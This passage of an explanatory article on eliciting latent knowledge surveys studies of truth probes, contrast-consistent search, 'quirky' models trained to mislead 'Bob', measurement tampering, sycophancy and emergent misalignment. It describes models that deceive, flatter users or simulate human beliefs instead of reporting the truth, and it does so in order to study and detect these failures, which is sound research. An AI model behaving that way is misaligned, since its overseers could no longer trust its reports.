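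The reasoning behind the theorem can also apply to training with an added penalty. Suppose an honest reporter achieves the best possible total once the penalty is included. If a dishonest reporter achieves the same total, training might produce either one, so developers would have to show that no dishonest reporter does as well. The counterexamples of 2021 and 2022 are attempts to describe, for each proposal, a dishonest reporter that matches the honest one. They do not show that training would find it, and most assume that simulating a human is easier than translating. That assumption may be false for a predictor whose concepts are close to ours, and even a simple penalty might then be enough.

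Christiano and colleagues recommend that developers who have to act without a solution train many reporters with different penalties and treat a plan as suspect if *any* of them reports tampering. A reporter that gives an alarming answer no human would have given is probably not just simulating a human. A single honest reporter could protect the owner even if all the others were human simulators. The method would fail if none of the reporters was honest, and it would be useless if training rewarded them for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

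## What have experiments with trained models found?

Nobody has built a SmartVault, but researchers have studied smaller versions of the problem in *language models*, networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. Experiments are useful when the truth and a rival, such as what a user believes, call for different answers, because only then can the results show which of the two a model's answers or internal states match.

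Many of these experiments use a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict one thing, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's activations. A linear probe scores activations by how far they lie along a single direction. If true and false statements get different scores, researchers often call that direction a *truth direction*.

A probe's accuracy shows only that the direction it found correlates with the truth on the test statements. The network's answers may not depend on that direction, just as the weather does not depend on the barometer. To test for dependence, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change, as in activation patching.

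### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling a representation inside a language model a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy**: it matches the truth on matters the model could be expected to know.
- **Coherence**: it treats related statements consistently, such as a statement and its negation.
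- **Uniformity**: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use**: the model relies on it when working out what to output.

Researchers look inside the model because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs fail. An experimenter can ask a person for the probability *x* of some event, then pay 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *x*² dollars if it does not. A person who announces 0.8 earns 96 cents if the event happens and 36 cents if it does not, and people earn the most on average by announcing what they really believe. This method fails with a language model because the model cannot receive the money, but researchers can read and alter every number inside it.

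Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument, made by some critics, that a system that only predicts words cannot have beliefs. They reply that the critics confuse the goal of a process with the means of reaching it. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, yet people still track the truth about some things. The same reply would apply to a predictor that learned only from camera footage.

Of the four standards, use is closest to Fodor's condition, because both concern what an answer depends on. But the human simulator could do well on all four. Its record of what a careful person would think is accurate throughout training and reasonably coherent. The record also covers any subject on which people have opinions, and it determines every answer. To detect the simulator, researchers have to measure accuracy in cases where people are wrong.

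*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers in 2023 to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and that Levinstein and Herrmann showed that such probes did not generalise even to negations. A probe that accepts both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" is presumably detecting something other than truth.

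### Finding truth without labels

If human labels teach a reporter human mistakes, one remedy is to do without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method of this kind called *contrast-consistent search*. It gives the model each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". After removing the average difference between the two endings, it trains a probe to assign each text a probability of being true. For each pair, the probe's loss is

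[p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + min{p(Yes), p(No)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. Burns and colleagues thought that few features of a model other than its knowledge would fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimise the loss used in contrast-consistent search by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Suppose a probe assigns 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question has an odd number of letters, and does the reverse when the number is even. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question. A probe that tracks what people believe does just as well, even when they are wrong, because the method rewards coherence and someone who thinks that the diamond is in the vault does not also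 think that it is missing.

The theorem does not show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and tested whether the probes could separate positive reviews from negative ones. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. Many probes instead predicted perfectly which word had been added.

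In another experiment, each prompt included the opinion of Alice, described as an expert, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A subtler version only described Alice's general attitude and asked about the topics of short texts. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes learned her opinion. The probes had the same data and objective and differed only in their random starting values, which makes this an example of reporter non-identifiability in a trained network.

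Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested more methods on Llama 3.1 models, with more realistic distractions. Some methods learned from labels on easy cases, such as which of two numbers is larger, and then judged solutions to school maths problems. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation reduced it by less than 5 points for most methods. On political claims from a fact-checking website, almost every method sorted the claims by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were true.

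Canavan and colleagues also trained probes on computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe, much as the vault's training data contains no undetectable tampering. They measured performance by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Only one method, which had learned from the number comparisons, exceeded 0.75 at telling malicious commands from safe ones. It reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

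When the researchers mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, which have no agreed answer, every method was roughly as confident about the values as about the maths. This would be a serious fault in a reporter whose predictor no longer tracks the diamond.

### Models that give Bob the wrong answer

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, taught models to give wrong answers on purpose. They trained eight language models separately on each of twelve sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training rewarded correct answers when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and a particular kind of mistake when "Bob" appeared. In addition problems, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so a model should tell Bob that 21 + 34 = 65 is true.

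The researchers then trained probes only on prompts with Alice. In these prompts the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to read either one. Only the prompts with Bob would show which one it had learned. The best probes recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between a probe that followed Bob's mistakes and one that followed the truth. When the researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, the best method still recovered 75%.

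Mallen and colleagues also report that a probe's answers depended on which layer it read. Probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's false one. The researchers therefore suggest using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as it does on the best layer. An engineer can apply this rule without knowing the right answers to Bob's questions.

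This is a strong result by the standard of accuracy, because the probes matched the truth where the model's output did not. But Alice is always right in these experiments, so a probe trained on her prompts might detect either whether a statement is true or whether *Alice would call it true*, and the two never differ. Mallen and colleagues considered the possibility that a model represents, in every prompt, what each character knows. Distinguishing the two interpretations would require training a model on an Alice who makes mistakes of her own.

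The models' training also posed an easier problem than the one that worries the vault's owner. The models had learned facts and arithmetic before anyone taught them Bob's rules, and most of the experiments used a light form of training that changes a network only slightly. When Mallen and colleagues retrained whole networks, the probes recovered less. Methods without labels also did worse. When the researchers fitted contrast-consistent search to all the data instead of only Alice's easy questions, the share of the difference it recovered fell from 54% to 15%.

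The same models were also used to test anomaly detection. A detector that had seen only Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.95. Johnston and colleagues later got less encouraging results from models of the same kind.

In 2023, Roger and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the vault. They studied *measurement tampering*, in which the measurements indicate that something happened although it did not. According to Mallen and colleagues, Roger's team trained models on several indirect measures of an outcome, then tested whether they could use probes and further training to predict the outcome itself, using only examples in which the measures were right. The measures correspond to the video, and these examples to scenes in which T is false. Unlike the quirky models, these models had no training on the outcome itself, so a failure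 might mean only that the model did not know the answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore thought the set-up less like the supervision of a very capable system.

### What Darwin would have believed

Other experiments compare what is true with what somebody believes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models imitate ten historical people and five typical figures from past eras. For each character, they wrote false statements the character would have believed and false statements on similar topics the character would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether.

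They compared *emergent misalignment* with several ways of making a model adopt a character. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly much more widely. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The rows for characters cover false beliefs from the character's era. In the last row, the probe result is for false claims about historical atrocities, while the other two figures cover a wider range of false claims.

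| Training | Rise in the probe's score | Model defends the false claim when challenged | Model later reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A model trained on examples to talk like Darwin will assert that the ether exists, but the probe's score for that statement barely changes, and the model usually withdraws the claim when challenged. Its answers follow the character, while its internal state still separates modern truths from the character's errors. Reading that internal state could help an owner in such a case. The other rows are less reassuring, because some kinds of training change the model's internal record of what is true as well as its answers.

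Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate the falsehoods a character believed from those the character rejected. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003 (parallel directions have a cosine of 1). So the truth probe does not seem to be detecting what the character believes. But the near-zero cosine is weaker evidence than it may appear that the model records truth and the character's beliefs independently, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular too.

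The more serious rival explanation is that the direction tracks what people believe now. The experimenters accept every statement they labelled "true", so such a direction would pass these tests as easily as one that tracked the truth. The vault's owner needs to separate truth from what the evaluator thinks, whereas Darwin's mistakes help to separate it from what Darwin thought. Sturgeon and colleagues mention a related doubt, that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

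A toy model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests how such a direction could arise. Each training text contains two facts, which are either both correct or both random. A one-layer network learned to check the first fact and to predict the second with more confidence when the first was correct, so its record of truth helps it predict the text. But "correct" here means only that a fact fits the pattern shared by the reliable texts. If all of those texts repeated the same mistake, the network would presumably treat it as correct.

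Models can also confuse "it is true" with "the user believes it" in the opposite direction to the human simulator, answering from the facts when asked about the user's belief. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested whether models would confirm that a user held a belief the user had stated. When the belief was false, the models often checked the claim and ignored the question about the user. They paid more attention to the claim when they made this mistake, and suppressing that attention partly corrected the answers of at least one model. Adding a single instruction also helped.

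### Does the answer depend on the direction?

All the probe results so far are correlational. To test whether the models' answers depend on a probe's direction, Mallen and colleagues reflected the activations about their average along that direction, so that a state on the "true" side moved to the same distance on the "false" side. Directions found by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones affected the answers much more than directions found by logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier. But the effects were relatively small in the middle layers, where the subtraction-based probes carried over best from Alice to Bob. The researchers measured the effects on answers to Bob, which follow his rule, so it is unclear how much a record of the truth should affect those answers.

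*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a sharper separation in Minerva-7B. A linear probe distinguished true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77. The researchers then erased the probe's direction from the model's activations on 25 prompts where the model suppressed the correct answer. This did not restore the correct answer on any of them, but erasing the direction for the false word instead restored it on 11.

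The probe found a direction that tracked the truth, but erasing that direction did not make the model's false answers true. If the direction was the model's record of the truth, there was little reason to expect that erasing it would produce true answers. The experiment shows that the model did not need the direction to keep giving false answers. It does not show whether the model uses the direction for anything else.

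*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared truth directions for particular kinds of statement with one that worked across all of them. Steering a model along most of the specialised directions made it slightly more truthful, apparently by making it more confident of answers it already had right. Steering along the general direction made it less truthful, and steering along a direction specific to *sycophancy* (agreeing with users to please them) reduced truthfulness even more. An engineer monitoring a vault would want the general direction, since nobody knows in advance what kind of trick will occur, but the model seemed to make better use of the specialised ones.

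Even a general truth direction may depend on how researchers look for it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth directions vary by layer and by whether the prompt asks the model to judge correctness. Probes on early layers seemed to pick up surface features of the text.

The way researchers fit a probe also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) swaps activations between inputs along a probe's direction, then checks whether the output changes to match. For example, a swap between two people in Llama-2-7B should change the answer about when one was born to the other's decade of birth. The paper finds that probes fitted for accuracy without regularization, which restrains their weights, tend to select features that do not control the output as they should. It compares these probes against directions chosen by the results of interventions. Those directions are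 a better starting point for the honest-reporter problem, although they still need swaps in which the truth and its rivals differ.

### Reporters and evaluators made from language models

The reporter in the vault has to answer any question in ordinary language, but a probe usually answers only one. *Activation oracles*, which *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes as decoders trained to interpret another model's activations, come closer to the reporter. That paper instead trains a second personality inside the model, with direct access to the model's states. If people can check every training answer, either design might learn to say what a person would conclude from the text, just as the human simulator says what a person would conclude from the video.

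Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, start from the contrast between the direct translator and the human simulator. They change the training prompts rather than the activations. During training, the prompt describes how good the evaluator is, and when the model is later used, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training.

In their arithmetic experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem and a model had to say whether it was right. If the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* was the evaluator's "suggestibility". During training *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and when it was above 1, agreeing with a wrong answer earned a higher reward than rejecting it. At test time the prompt gave the suggestibility as zero.

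Models trained with these descriptions of the evaluator wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for models trained without them and 47.6% for models that saw shuffled descriptions. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These averages combine six runs in which the model learned to adjust its answers to the evaluator and three in which it remained sycophantic. False agreement rose again as the description became more permissive, so the answers depended on how the evaluator was described as well as on the sum.

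A second experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. Graders based on another language model rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training articles had no labels. The original model, before training on the slanted articles, scored 82.0%.

Neither experiment looked inside the model, so neither tested whether it used a record of the truth. An evaluation simulator that imitated whichever evaluator the prompt described would produce the same results in arithmetic. Such a simulator could still give the true answer whenever the model knew it, if the prompt described an evaluator who could see everything in the vault and the imitation was perfect. But the model would have to work out what that evaluator would say from its own knowledge of the vault. Training in arithmetic helped with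 this because the correct answer earned the higher reward whenever *s* was below 1, so the model saw examples in which a strict evaluator rewarded the truth. In the vault, no evaluator available in training gives the right verdict on undetectable tampering.

### When the experimenters know the truth

In the tests of truthfulness, the experimenters know the right answers but withhold them from the method being tested. Mallen and colleagues, for example, could calculate the sums that Bob got wrong. They chose this approach because, as they point out, nobody could measure progress on questions that human experts can't answer.

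Even methods without labels need some of this knowledge. Contrast-consistent search can find a direction that separates two groups of statements, but it does not identify which group is true, so researchers usually choose the end that agrees better with known answers. This choice alone can make a method look good. Mallen and colleagues report an earlier finding that some random directions did well once researchers had chosen the end this way. In the vault, labelled easy cases could show which end corresponded to true statements, but not whether the direction tracked D or V.

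Friedl and colleagues describe how astronomers inferred Neptune's position before anyone could check it directly. The planet is too faint to see with the naked eye, so they calculated its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. Researchers could test reporters in a similar way by recording their answers to questions that nobody can yet check and waiting for better instruments. Experimenters could not leak the answers into the training data, because they would not know them. But the test would not detect tampering that no later instrument exposes, and Canavan and colleagues warn that failures of this kind may go unnoticed until they become catastrophic.
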